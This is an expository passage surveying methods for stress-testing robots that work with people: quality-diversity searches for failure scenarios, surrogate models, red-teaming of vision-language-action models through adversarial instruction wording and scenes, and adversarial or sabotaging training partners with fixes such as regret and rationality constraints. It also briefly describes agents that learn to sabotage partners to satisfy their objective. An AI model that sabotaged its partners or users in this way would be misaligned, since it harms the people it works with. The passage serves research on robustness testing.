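They tested a system for shared control of a robot arm. A user steers the arm with a joystick towards one of two bottles. The robot isn't told which, so it estimates a probability for each bottle and updates it from the joystick movements. It then adds its own motion to the user's. The algorithm, called hindsight optimisation, was widely used and had seemed reliable.

A scenario consists of the positions of the bottles, within an area of 25 by 20 centimetres, and five numbers d₁ to d₅ that describe the user. The simulated user steers along a straight line to the chosen bottle through five intermediate points, and each number shifts one point sideways by up to 5 centimetres. One axis of the grid is the distance between the bottles, in 25 steps. The other, in 100 steps, is how far the user strays from the straight path:

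v = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²)

The outcome is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds. The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. Generate 100 random scenarios, simulate them and place each in the cell that matches its bottle distance and its v.
2. Pick a stored scenario at random and change it slightly, typically moving the bottles by about a centimetre and the points on the user's path by about half a centimetre.
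3. Simulate the new scenario, time it and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Store it if that cell is empty or if it took longer than the scenario already there. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 10,000 scenarios have run.

The search makes each new scenario by slightly changing a stored one, so it can use a failure in one cell as a starting point for finding failures in nearby cells. The usual measure of success, the QD-score, adds up the outcomes stored in all the cells and counts empty cells as zero. It rises when the search fills more cells or finds slower scenarios for filled ones.

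MAP-Elites filled 63.0% of the grid on average, with a QD-score of 11,216. Random sampling filled 48.4% and scored 7,782. CMA-ES, a strong general-purpose optimiser that searched only for slow scenarios, filled 38.9% and scored 7,422. Dividing each score by the number of filled cells gives about 7.1 seconds per cell for MAP-Elites, 6.4 for random sampling and 7.6 for CMA-ES. CMA-ES therefore found the slowest scenarios on average, but fewer types of them.

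Random sampling misses much of the grid for a geometric reason. If each of the five shifts is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5 centimetres, v is usually around 6 centimetres. For v to be below 1 centimetre, all five shifts must be tiny at once. The chance of that is the volume of a five-dimensional ball of radius 1 divided by the volume of a cube of side 10:

(8π²/15) × 1⁵ / 10⁵ ≈ 0.00005

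or about 1 in 19,000. A run of 10,000 random scenarios would probably contain no user who steers almost perfectly.

### Failure with a nearly perfect user

The search found failures with such users. When one bottle stood close behind the other and the user steered almost straight for the far one, the arm stopped at the near bottle and stayed there, even though the user kept steering towards the far one.

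Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. First, the robot's cost function, which scores how much remains to be done for each possible target, dropped sharply once the arm came near any bottle. When the arm passed the near bottle, the robot therefore became almost certain that this bottle was the target. Second, the simulated user pushed the joystick in proportion to the distance to the next point on the path, so the push was weak near each point and the robot's own motion towards the near bottle cancelled it out. When the researchers removed the part of the cost function that caused the drop, the arm reached the right bottle.

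They also reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reports that Nikolaidis's group later used the failures to redesign the cost function. The search took only about 20 minutes per run on a 64-core computer. Averaging over ordinary users would have shown that the robot was sometimes slow, but not that bottles in a line were the cause.

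The same search can compare algorithms. Fontaine and Nikolaidis placed an obstacle on the table and ran the search on linear blending, which takes a weighted average of the user's movement and the robot's. The arm sometimes hit the obstacle even with a nearly perfect user. If the user steers round the left side and the robot round the right, the average of the two safe paths goes through the obstacle. Hindsight optimisation avoided these collisions.

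### Predicting outcomes instead of simulating them

Running ten thousand simulations is practical when each takes a few seconds, but in a longer task, such as one in which a person labels three boxes while a robot stamps them, each can take a couple of minutes. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) reduced the time needed by using a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts how a scenario will turn out. It first predicts which parts of the workspace the person and the robot will occupy, then uses that to predict the completion time and the scenario's position in the grid.

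The method has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a quality-diversity search fills a temporary grid using only the network's predictions, which take very little compute. In the outer loop, the researchers take a selection of those scenarios, move any boxes that overlap or lie off the table, and run the full simulation. They add the true results to the final grid and to the network's training data. If the network wrongly predicts a disaster, the search will favour scenarios based on that mistake, but simulating them will reveal the error and retraining on the results will correct it.

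The predictions do not need to be very accurate. Only 2–4% landed in exactly the right cell, although most were within a few cells of it, and the scenarios were still varied enough to fill the real grid quickly.

The table gives QD-scores after 10,000 full simulations. CMA-MAE is a newer search that learns which changes improve the grid, instead of changing scenarios at random. The first surrogate method runs CMA-MAE on the network's predictions. The second also uses the network's gradients, which show how small changes to a scenario would alter the prediction. Bhatt and colleagues searched the labelling task with two grids. Scores are comparable only within a column.

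| Search method | Joystick task | Labelling, by box spacing and wrong guesses | Labelling, by robot path and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| Surrogate | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| Surrogate with gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |

The surrogate methods clearly beat random sampling in every column, but their advantage over simpler searches was less consistent. In the joystick task, about two thirds of the improvement over MAP-Elites came from switching to CMA-MAE rather than from adding a surrogate. In the last column, the surrogate methods did not differ significantly from MAP-Elites. They saved computing time only in the labelling task, because the joystick task was already quick to simulate.

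In a further experiment, the search could change the simulated person's speed and rationality (how reliably they take the best route) as well as the positions of the boxes. The surrogate's advantage then disappeared, with a score of 120,790 against 120,687 for CMA-MAE alone. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the outcome is harder to predict because small changes in the person alter it more than small changes in the boxes do. If so, surrogates help less when the search varies human behaviour, which is the variation most relevant to robustness to people.

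A grid cell without a failure may mean that the robot is reliable there, or only that the search was too weak to find one. In the joystick experiments, a 2020 search with MAP-Elites found that the arm worked efficiently when the bottles were far apart and the user steered almost perfectly, but the surrogate methods later found failures in that same region.

### Would people behave like this?

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the labelling scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. In one, the robot set off for the nearest unfinished box before it had enough evidence that the person was going there too, and then had to travel all the way back to a different box. In another, it correctly inferred where the person was going, but a straight path took the arm close to its joint limits, so it had to stop and plan a new route. The delays therefore also happen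 on a real arm. Some other failures came from errors in the simulator, which the researchers fixed. For example, the simulated arm could not reach some boxes that the real arm could.

A recreation shows what the robot does if a person moves in a certain way, but not whether anyone would move that way. Bhatt and colleagues say so and explain that a study in which people moved freely would need a very large number of participants to observe such rare failures.

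Some of these failures are probably more realistic than others. Objects often stand one behind another, and people normally steer straight at the one they want, so the start of the bottle failure is realistic. The end is less realistic, because Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that a user could free the arm by pushing the joystick as hard as possible. A frustrated person might well do that and reach the bottle, though only by working against the robot. Cells with large values of v are harder to interpret. The five sideways shifts are independent, so a typical path is an irregular zigzag, whereas someone with a tremor shakes rhythmically and someone with weak muscles may drift to one side. A robot that copes with the zigzags could therefore still fail when the user has a tremor.

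Limits on the simulated person help exclude absurd behaviour but also restrict what the search can find. Bhatt and colleagues capped how slow and how irrational the person could be, and the failures fell into much the same categories as they had without the caps. Very slow users are rare in the general population but common among people who need physical assistance, so a cap that suits a factory may be wrong for a care robot.

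Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose two checks. Judges could try to tell generated scenarios from ones that people wrote, or researchers could arrange the objects as they were in a failure and see whether participants act in the way that caused it. The second check is stronger because it tests behaviour directly, and researchers don't have to wait for a rare, risky arrangement to arise. Nikolaidis suggests searching within a learned model of human behaviour, so that every candidate resembles something people do, but he lists realistic human models as an open problem. The natural-adversarial frontier of He and colleagues is another search for failures, with naturalness as one of its two axes.

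### Searches of general-purpose robots

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang et al., 2026) applies these searches to vision-language-action models, which produce robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. The human behaviour under test is the wording of the instruction. The paper uses quality-diversity search to find varied instructions that describe the task correctly but still make the robot fail. Any reader can judge whether a person might say a given sentence, so realism is much easier to study in wording than in lists of joystick movements.

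The wording of an instruction can greatly affect whether a robot succeeds. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (2026) used a search that rewards variety as well as failure, and found instructions that cut the average success rate from 93.33% to 5.85%. Because these wordings were selected for causing failure, the 5.85% figure is evidence of a serious weakness but doesn't measure how often users would run into it.

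Language models can also write test scenarios. *GenPHRI* (2026) describes a system that produced 50 scenarios of physical care, covering nine families of activity, with no human intervention. More than half involve limbs and other narrow parts of the body, where a robot has to follow tight curves. The system tests robot policies on human bodies that were absent from training. Generating scenarios this way avoids much of the labour of writing them by hand, though a language model, like a human writer, may overlook some cases.

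In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction fixed and searched for difficult scenes by varying 25 features, including the positions of objects, the lighting and the camera angle. They then trained each robot model on its own successes in the difficult scenes. The success rate of one model, π0.5, rose from 38.0% to 81.8% on difficult scenes held out from that training, but fell from 98.4% to 95.6% on the standard tasks.

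Zhao and colleagues' scenes contain no people, but their scoring rule matters for searches that include them. They ran each scene four times and gave it a score of zero if the robot failed every time. This steers the search away from impossible scenes and guarantees a success to learn from, but it also discards some scenes that are merely hard. A robot that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail four times in a row in about 32% of cases. The rule would also have discarded the scene with two bottles in a line, because the arm failed on every attempt in that deterministic simulation, although a small change to the cost function was enough to make it succeed.

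## Worst-case partners and the problem of sabotage

The most demanding measure of robustness is the score an agent would earn with the worst partner it could possibly have. In the notation used earlier, that score is

W(πᴿ) = min over πᴴ of J(πᴿ, πᴴ)

Researchers estimate an agent's worst-case score by freezing the agent and training an adversarial partner, a policy rewarded for lowering that score. The result is only an upper bound on the worst-case score, because a better search might find a more harmful partner. This method has exposed serious weaknesses in competitive games. In cooperative tasks, it tends to produce partners that just block the task, so researchers need a rule to exclude such partners.

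### Adversarial opponents in competitive games

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned zero-sum games, such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks, by self-play. They froze each victim, so that it stopped learning, and trained an opponent to beat it. Because a frozen victim behaves like part of the environment, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the opponent without access to the victim's network. The opponents trained for 20 million time steps, compared with at least 680 million for the victims.

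In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary but lost 78% against a normal blocker. The adversary had therefore won because of what the runner saw, rather than by physically blocking it.

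Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp were also outside the runner's training data, but they won less than 1% of games. An agent can therefore cope with a lot of strange behaviour and still fail against behaviour that a search has selected to defeat it.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A new adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner, this time by tripping it.

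These failures are real flaws, because the blinded runner beat the adversary easily. Gleave and colleagues avoided collaborative games such as driving, where even the best possible policy may be exploitable.

### Why the worst partner reveals so little in cooperation

In a cooperative task, a partner who minimises the agent's score also minimises their own. One partner can often do this alone, as in the Forced Coordination kitchen. In other kitchens, a cook can do it by standing in front of the only plate dispenser. A search for the partner who produces the lowest score will therefore find one who blocks the task, and good and bad agents get the same score with that partner.

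If a partner sabotages every agent it is paired with, a test with that partner cannot rank the agents, and an agent that trains with it has nothing to learn. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this behaviour self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. It occurs when an adversarial objective leads a player to act against its own interest in the underlying game. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes a simple case. Two agents have to meet at one of four checkpoints inside a boundary, and an agent that has learned to sabotage unfamiliar partners can leave the area.

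How much harm a partner can do through sabotage depends on the task. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of training a cooperative agent, one of which pairs it with partners who minimise its score. That method did best in Overcooked's Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where each cook can make soup alone. It did worse than all the other existing methods tested in Forced Coordination and in a foraging game, where coordination is essential.

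### A game small enough to solve

The sabotage problem has two common fixes. One replaces the score with regret, which counts only losses that a better agent could have avoided. The other keeps the score but requires the partner to be rational, meaning it is a best response to some possible teammate.

Suppose two cooks, an assistive agent and its partner, choose at the same time which way to walk round a loop. Both earn 1 if they choose the same direction and 0 if they get in each other's way. The partner can also block the loop, in which case both earn −1.

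| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise | Partner blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 | −1 |

This game is an illustration, but it behaves like an example that Lauffer and colleagues analyse. Let p be the probability that the agent goes clockwise. Its average score is p with a clockwise partner, 1 − p with an anticlockwise partner and −1 with a blocker. The plain worst case is

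min(p, 1 − p, −1) = −1

whatever p is. It selects the blocker and gives no reason to prefer one agent to another.

Regret can be written as

Regret(πᴿ, πᴴ) = max over π of J(π, πᴴ) − J(πᴿ, πᴴ)

The regret is 1 − p with the clockwise partner and p with the anticlockwise one. With the blocker it is −1 − (−1) = 0, because no agent could have done better. The largest regret is therefore the greater of p and 1 − p, which is smallest at p = ½.

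The rationality requirement leads to the same agent. Going in either direction is a best response to a teammate who goes the same way. Blocking always earns −1, whereas going in either direction earns at least 0, so blocking is never a best response. The worst remaining partner gives the agent the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest at p = ½.

An agent that chooses each direction with equal probability earns 0.5 on average with either kind of partner, or with one who mixes the two directions. No other value of p guarantees as much. Lauffer and colleagues report the same guarantee in their example. This guarantee applies to a single choice made without knowing the partner's. If the cooks played many rounds, an agent that copied its partner's last direction would earn close to 1 per round with anyone who kept going the same way.

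### Regret and its gaps

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces the worst-case rule to Abraham Wald and the rule of minimising the largest regret to Leonard Savage, two founders of decision theory. It applies both rules to a program that designs mazes for a learning agent. If the designer is rewarded for the agent's failures, it builds mazes whose goal is unreachable. The paper's regret-based alternative, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the designer for the gap between the two agents' scores. The designer then gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because both agents fail.

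They also proved that minimising the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists. This result holds when every outcome is clearly a success or a failure and the gap between the two is larger than any difference within either group.

A maze is the same for every agent that enters it, but a partner can sabotage the agent under test and cooperate with the second agent used for comparison. The loss then counts as avoidable because the second agent did well, even though the agent under test could not have avoided it.

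The other problem is that a partner can produce high regret by playing poorly. In an example by Wang and colleagues, a partner chooses between X, which earns 5 whatever the agent does, and Y, which earns 1 if the agent picks A and 0 if it picks B. Regret is always zero with X, and with Y it equals the probability that the agent picks B. A partner who maximises regret therefore plays Y against any agent that sometimes picks B, although the pair then earns at least 4 points less than it would with X.

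Wang and colleagues add a competence term, so that the partner maximises regret plus λ times the best score any agent could earn with them. They prove that the best achievable score with the resulting partner is then at least

(λ · Rmax + Rmin) / (λ + 1)

where Rmax is the most that any pair can earn and Rmin is the least that any partner can make the agent earn. With λ = 1, the guarantee is halfway between the two, and with λ = 3 it is three quarters of the way up.

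This version applies only to the whole task, measured from its start. A partner can still satisfy it by cooking well while the teammate takes the expected route and stopping for good once the teammate leaves that route. The researchers therefore apply regret and the competence term from every situation that arises in training, including those that arise only with the agent under test.

One experiment compared this objective with plain regret in a five-round game with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, where either player can end the game by spoiling it. Play can continue after 341 possible histories. Partners trained on plain regret were almost certain to spoil the game after more than a third of these histories, while partners trained on the new objective almost never spoiled it after any of them.

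Training with the new partners produced the highest average score of the seven methods in five of six tasks, all except Asymmetric Advantages. More helpful training partners did not always produce better agents. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, agents coped best with unfamiliar partners when the competence term had an intermediate weight.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) introduced GOAT, which also uses regret but limits the adversary to partners generated by a frozen model.

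### The rationality constraint

With the constraint of Lauffer and colleagues, the search for the worst partner becomes

min over πᴴ of J(πᴿ, πᴴ), subject to πᴴ being a best response to some teammate policy π′

The teammate π′ need not be the agent under test or resemble anyone the partner will ever meet. In a zero-sum game, the constraint has no effect, because the opponent who hurts the agent most is already playing a best response to that agent.

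Research on adversarial diversity trains several pairs of agents to score well with their own partners and badly with everyone else's. This is meant to produce different conventions, but agents can also meet the objective by sabotaging strangers. An earlier repair, the CoMeDi method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, tries to prevent this with practice games that switch between familiar and unfamiliar partners, so that an agent cannot be sure which kind it has. The paper acknowledges that agents can defeat the method if they can signal who they are at every step without lowering their score.

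Lauffer and colleagues give an example in which hiding the partner's identity cannot help, because there is nothing to observe. One player chooses A or B and the other chooses C, D or E:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The natural pair of conventions is A with C and B with E. Each convention earns 1, and swapping partners earns 0. If the first pair replaces C with D, its own score falls by 0.1, but the score when B is matched with the swapped partner falls from 0 to −1. This change improves the adversarial diversity objective unless the objective gives very little weight to low scores between pairs. The constraint rules out D because D is worse than C whichever row the teammate plays, and so is never a best response.

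### How rational policy gradient works

Checking the constraint directly would mean searching through all possible teammates for every candidate partner. Rational policy gradient, the algorithm that Lauffer and colleagues propose, avoids this by giving the adversary a training companion called a manipulator. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and learns only to raise their joint score. The manipulator learns to play in whatever way will teach the adversary habits that harm the victim. One round of training goes as follows:

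1. Copy the adversary, let the copy play with the manipulator, and take one or more learning steps that raise the score they share.
2. Pair the updated copy with the victim and record the victim's score.
3. Calculate how a small change in the manipulator's behaviour would have altered what the copy learned, and through that the victim's score. Adjust the manipulator so as to lower the victim's score.
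4. Let the real adversary take one learning step with the manipulator.

After many rounds, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

For example, if the victim always walks clockwise, the manipulator can walk anticlockwise. The adversary learns to walk anticlockwise too, because that is how it and the manipulator deliver soup together, and this habit then gets in the victim's way.

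The third step differentiates through another agent's learning, which produces noisy estimates and requires large batches of games. In the paper's experiments, the rational version of adversarial diversity took about three times as long as the ordinary version.

An adversary that has practised only with the manipulator may behave erratically when it meets the victim, and the manipulator could exploit that behaviour instead of teaching a coherent strategy. To prevent this, the researchers also train the adversary a little with the victim, with a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked. Too much of this training would cancel the manipulator's influence. The researchers have no proof that the algorithm converges to rational partners.

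The algorithm is stricter than the constraint in one respect. A best response only has to be at least as good as the alternatives, so ties count. If a teammate blocks the only plate dispenser for the whole game, the pair scores zero whatever the partner does, so every policy, including blocking, is a best response to that teammate. In the loop game, the constraint excluded blocking only because the agent had no blocking move of its own. Under the algorithm, an adversary paired with a manipulator that blocks has no reason to prefer any action, so it cannot learn sabotage in this way. Requiring the partner and the imagined teammate to earn some minimum score together would exclude this case from the definition.

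### What the rational attacks found

Lauffer and colleagues first attacked an agent trained by self-play in Overcooked's Cramped Room, where it scored 240 with a copy of itself. An ordinary adversary reduced the score to zero by blocking the plate dispenser, which revealed nothing about the agent. The rational adversary reduced it to 4.6, or less than one soup every four games. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving round each other clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise. The project page gives the rational adversary's score as zero, a small difference compared with the fall from 240.

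A designer can use this kind of failure because a person might well walk anticlockwise, and an agent that stepped aside would lose little.

The researchers then compared seven training methods in a game where two players collect red and green coins. When the players meet, the game draws one coin from each player's collection, and both earn 1 if the colours match. Neither player can see where the other is in this version. The table shows each agent's average reward in training and under three attacks. The plain attack minimises the agent's score, and the rational attack does the same under the constraint. The rational regret attack searches for a partner with whom a second agent does well but the attacked agent does not. In the first column, "rational" marks training methods to which the researchers added manipulators.

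| Training method | In training | Plain attack | Rational attack | Rational regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, rational | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret training (PAIRED) | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret training, rational | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
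| Adversarial diversity, rational | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The column of zeros under the plain attack shows the predicted failure. The adversary collected no coins, so every agent looked equally bad. Agents trained with ordinary adversarial training or adversarial diversity also earned nothing with any partner, because sabotage had spoiled their training.

The two rational attacks rank the agents' robustness differently. Self-play ties for first place under one and has the lowest score of any working agent under the other. The difference comes from how well each attack searches for damaging partners. Both work under the same constraint, so the partner who held the self-play agent to 0.16 was also available to the rational attack. That attack sought only a low score, so it should have reached 0.16 or lower, but it stopped at 0.96. Lauffer and colleagues themselves describe it as inconsistent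 at finding weaknesses.

Judging each agent by the lower of its two scores is safer. Rational regret training then comes first with 0.84, followed by rational adversarial training with 0.72. These scores are upper bounds, since a stronger attack might lower them. The regret-trained agent may also have had an advantage, because it trained against an adversary with much the same objective as the regret attack.

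### Agents trained with the constraint

Lauffer and colleagues compared three methods meant to produce agents with different conventions in Cramped Room. Ordinary adversarial diversity scored 240 when each agent played with its own partner and 1.25 when partners were swapped. CoMeDi scored 220 and 2. Videos show the agents standing in front of the plate dispenser when paired with an unfamiliar partner, so their low scores with swapped partners are weak evidence of incompatible conventions. The third method, adversarial diversity with manipulators, scored 240 in both cases.

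The researchers conclude that Cramped Room has very little genuine diversity, and that agents score badly together there only if something rewards sabotage. Their own attack complicates this conclusion, because a partner that walked the other way ruined a self-play agent's performance in the same kitchen. The two results are compatible if the agents trained with manipulators had learned to adjust to either direction, or had all settled on the same one.

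The coin game gives clearer evidence of adjustment. In the version where players can see each other, agents trained with manipulators came to specialise in different colours. When two specialists met, each first collected its own colour, then went back for a matching coin and earned part of the reward. CoMeDi agents reduced the reward to zero in the same situation. When the researchers added a square that reduced both players' reward by 0.1 for every step someone stood on it, CoMeDi agents learned to stand there with unfamiliar partners.

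In a wider test, Lauffer and colleagues trained agents with each method from five random starting points and had every pair play 1,000 games. Self-play agents often scored close to zero with agents from other methods. In Forced Coordination, they could not even work with self-play agents whose training differed only in how much randomness it encouraged. Agents trained with manipulators did better than the alternatives in the Overcooked kitchens, and about as well or better in a simplified version of Hanabi. No people took part, so the results show robustness only to other trained agents, most of which are more consistent than a human player.

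### An adversary that stays close to the teammate

A third repair forbids nothing but makes unusual behaviour costly. In the method of Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, two agents learn together, and each also practises with an adversary that pays a penalty for departing from the teammate's current policy. The agent maximises

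min over π̃ of [ J(πᴿ, π̃) + (1/τ) · KL(π̃, πᴴ) ]

where π̃ is the adversary, πᴴ is the teammate, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A small τ keeps the adversary close to the teammate, and a large τ brings back the unrestricted worst case.

In the loop game, suppose the teammate goes clockwise 90% of the time, anticlockwise 10% of the time, and never blocks. With τ = 2, the adversary facing a clockwise agent goes anticlockwise about 45% of the time. It never blocks, because the penalty for an action the teammate never takes is infinite. A neural network usually gives every action some small probability, so in practice sabotage would be heavily penalised but not impossible.

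Qu and colleagues built a simulated kitchen in which each cook receives a small individual penalty for moving. Ordinary training always produced pairs in which one cook worked and the other stood idle. When two idle cooks from different pairs were put together, they achieved little. When training included the adversary, both cooks learned to work, because an agent that relies on its teammate loses heavily if the teammate stops. In a game of tag, agents trained this way scored slightly lower in training but higher with new teammates. The researchers also trained pairs of small language models that debate school mathematics problems. The share of problems that both models answered correctly rose from 0.711 to 0.848 in the pairing that gained most, and from 0.605 to 0.622 in the one that gained least.

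However, the penalty measures distance from a trained agent, and a person may behave very differently from that agent in ways the penalty discouraged the adversary from exploring.

### Tremors, lapses and strange teammates

A patient's tremor does not help any robot that can make progress, so the rationality constraint excludes a simulated person's policy that produces the shaking, at least when ties do not count. If the simulator instead adds the tremor to the body, as Assistive Gym does, the policy covers only the movements the person chooses, and those can be the best available to someone whose arm shakes. An engineer who uses the constraint therefore has to build each impairment into the body beforehand, because the search will not discover one.

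A lapse of attention is harder to treat as part of the patient's body. A patient who drops their arm halfway through a scratch gets less reward with almost any robot than one who keeps it raised, so the constraint excludes this patient too. It may allow a patient who never moves, because staying still is a best response to a robot that can only reach a stationary target.

Regret is better suited to such people. When the patient's arm drops, a robot that follows it down does better than one that keeps reaching for the old position, and regret measures that difference. If the patient gives no sign of where the itch is and no robot could find it, regret is rightly low. In a care setting, even the partner who chose Y over X in Wang and colleagues' example may be someone who cannot do X and who still deserves an agent that picks A.

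Other human reactions look exactly like sabotage. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the session if anyone comes too close. The chef could be following a safety rule, or it could have learned to stop in order to raise another agent's regret. They therefore define sabotage by an agent's training objective rather than its behaviour. A frightened patient who freezes when a robot arm comes too near behaves like the chef. The rationality constraint can admit this patient, because a robot that keeps its distance never triggers the freeze. Wang and colleagues' competence term counts against the patient, because no robot can do much after the freeze. A care robot should still be tested with such a patient.

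The constraint can also admit behaviour that no person would show. If a robot starts scratching only after the patient has waved three times, then waving three times is a best response to it. The constraint requires only that such a robot could exist, so it admits the waving even if nobody has built one. People do walk anticlockwise round kitchens, but the constraint does not favour that over waving. Neither regret nor rationality uses evidence of how people behave, so judging whether a harmful partner is plausible requires a comparison with real human behaviour.

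## What it means for behaviour to be natural

Naturalness is how closely behaviour resembles a reference set of human behaviour, on a stated measure. Researchers have defined it in three ways. Behaviour counts as natural if a predictive model of people assigns it a high enough probability, if a model trained on human or cooperative behaviour can produce it, or if a classifier cannot distinguish it from reference recordings.

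Research on image recognition gave an early reason to distinguish artificial tests from natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions altered photographs artificially, for example with noise or simulated fog, while others used unaltered pictures, such as photographs from a new source. Robustness to the artificial changes gave little or no robustness to most of the natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped, but it didn't always work.

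Researchers can test image classifiers on real photographs because a photograph stays the same whichever classifier processes it. But a person reacts to the robot, so a recording of someone with one robot soon stops making sense when replayed with another. Testers therefore need a model of how people would respond, and a definition of natural behaviour to judge that model by.

### Likely under a predictive model

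Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes a method first published with four colleagues in 2020 as *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*. It helps a robot plan a path around a pedestrian. A worst-case planner avoids everywhere the pedestrian could possibly reach, which may leave the robot no room to move. A planner that trusts a model of the pedestrian's intentions is efficient but can be confidently wrong. The new method uses the model only to discard very unlikely actions, then treats all the remaining ones as equally possible:

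U(x) = { u : Σ₉ p(u | x, g) · b(g) ≥ δ }, with the sum running over the possible goals g

Here x is the pedestrian's position, u is the direction they walk in, b(g) is the robot's current belief that they are heading for g, and δ is the cut-off. The method also updates b(g) along each predicted path, because otherwise the predicted pedestrian could pick a new goal at every moment.

In the running example, the pedestrian's walking direction follows a normal distribution centred on the goal, with a standard deviation of 45°. If the robot is certain of the goal, a cut-off of 0.02 counts every direction within about 114° of the goal as plausible, including some that point partly away from it.

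The generous cut-off is useful when the model is wrong. In a test with a real robot, a person walked towards a point between the two goals in the model. The robot collided with the person when it used the exact probabilities, and the worst-case planner drove it out of the test area. With the cut-off, the robot corrected its course early and reached its goal. In simulations where pedestrians walked more or less directly to a known goal, predictions made with the cut-off covered about 45% of the worst-case area. This was roughly twice the area covered using the exact probabilities, but the predictions contained the pedestrian's true path more reliably.

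Bajcsy used the cut-off for planning, but a stress test could search among the same permitted actions. However, a test that checks each step separately can allow an implausible path made of plausible steps. A pedestrian with a known goal could walk at 110° to the goal's direction at every step, and each step would pass the cut-off. Under the model, the chance of ten independent steps at least that far off course is below one in a billion billion.

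### Producible by a trained model

GOAT, the training method that limits its adversary to partners from a frozen model, defines natural behaviour by what that model can generate. The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a recording of a player into a short code and the other turns a code back into a policy. The adversary chooses a code, and the frozen network plays the partner that the code describes, so the adversary never controls the partner's moves directly.

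*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* argues that such partners cannot sabotage the game, because the model learned only from cooperative play. However, the recordings came from simulated agents, not people. "Producible" therefore means similar to a population of simulated cooks that were all trying to make soup. The behaviour of a person who loses concentration may fall outside that range. The argument is also strongest for codes like those used in training, but the adversary's objective does not penalize unusual ones.

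Tests of automated cars use a definition of naturalness that is based on human data and allows for degrees. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) describes training a model to imitate human drivers, then training an adversarial driver to disturb the automated car, for example by braking suddenly. The adversary is rewarded for getting close to the car or hitting it, and for keeping its behaviour similar to the imitator's, as measured by KL divergence.

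### Indistinguishable from reference recordings

In their 2023 study, He and colleagues measured naturalness with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell two sources of data apart. One source is reference motion, and the other is the motion of an adversarial simulated patient. The network learns to output −1 for reference motion and +1 for adversarial motion by minimising

E[(D(τ) − 1)²] over adversarial motion + E[(D(τ) + 1)²] over reference motion

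where D(τ) is the score of a motion τ. (The printed formula has a stray exponential in the second term, which the paper's own derivation ignores.)

The best possible score follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability density of a motion under the adversary and q its density in the reference set. That motion contributes

p(D − 1)² + q(D + 1)²

to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives 2p(D − 1) + 2q(D + 1) = 0, and so

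D* = (p − q) / (p + q)

A motion three times as likely under the adversary as in the reference set scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The score is 0 for a motion that is equally likely under both and 1 for a motion that only the adversary produces. The same jerk of the arm can score differently under different adversaries, because the score depends on how likely each adversary is to produce it.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, derived this optimum for image generation and linked it to a standard measure of distance between distributions. If the discriminator is optimal, adding its average squared score over the two sources gives

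∫ (p − q)² / (p + q) dτ

This is the Pearson chi-squared divergence between p + q and 2p. It is 0 when the two sources are identical and 2 when they have nothing in common.

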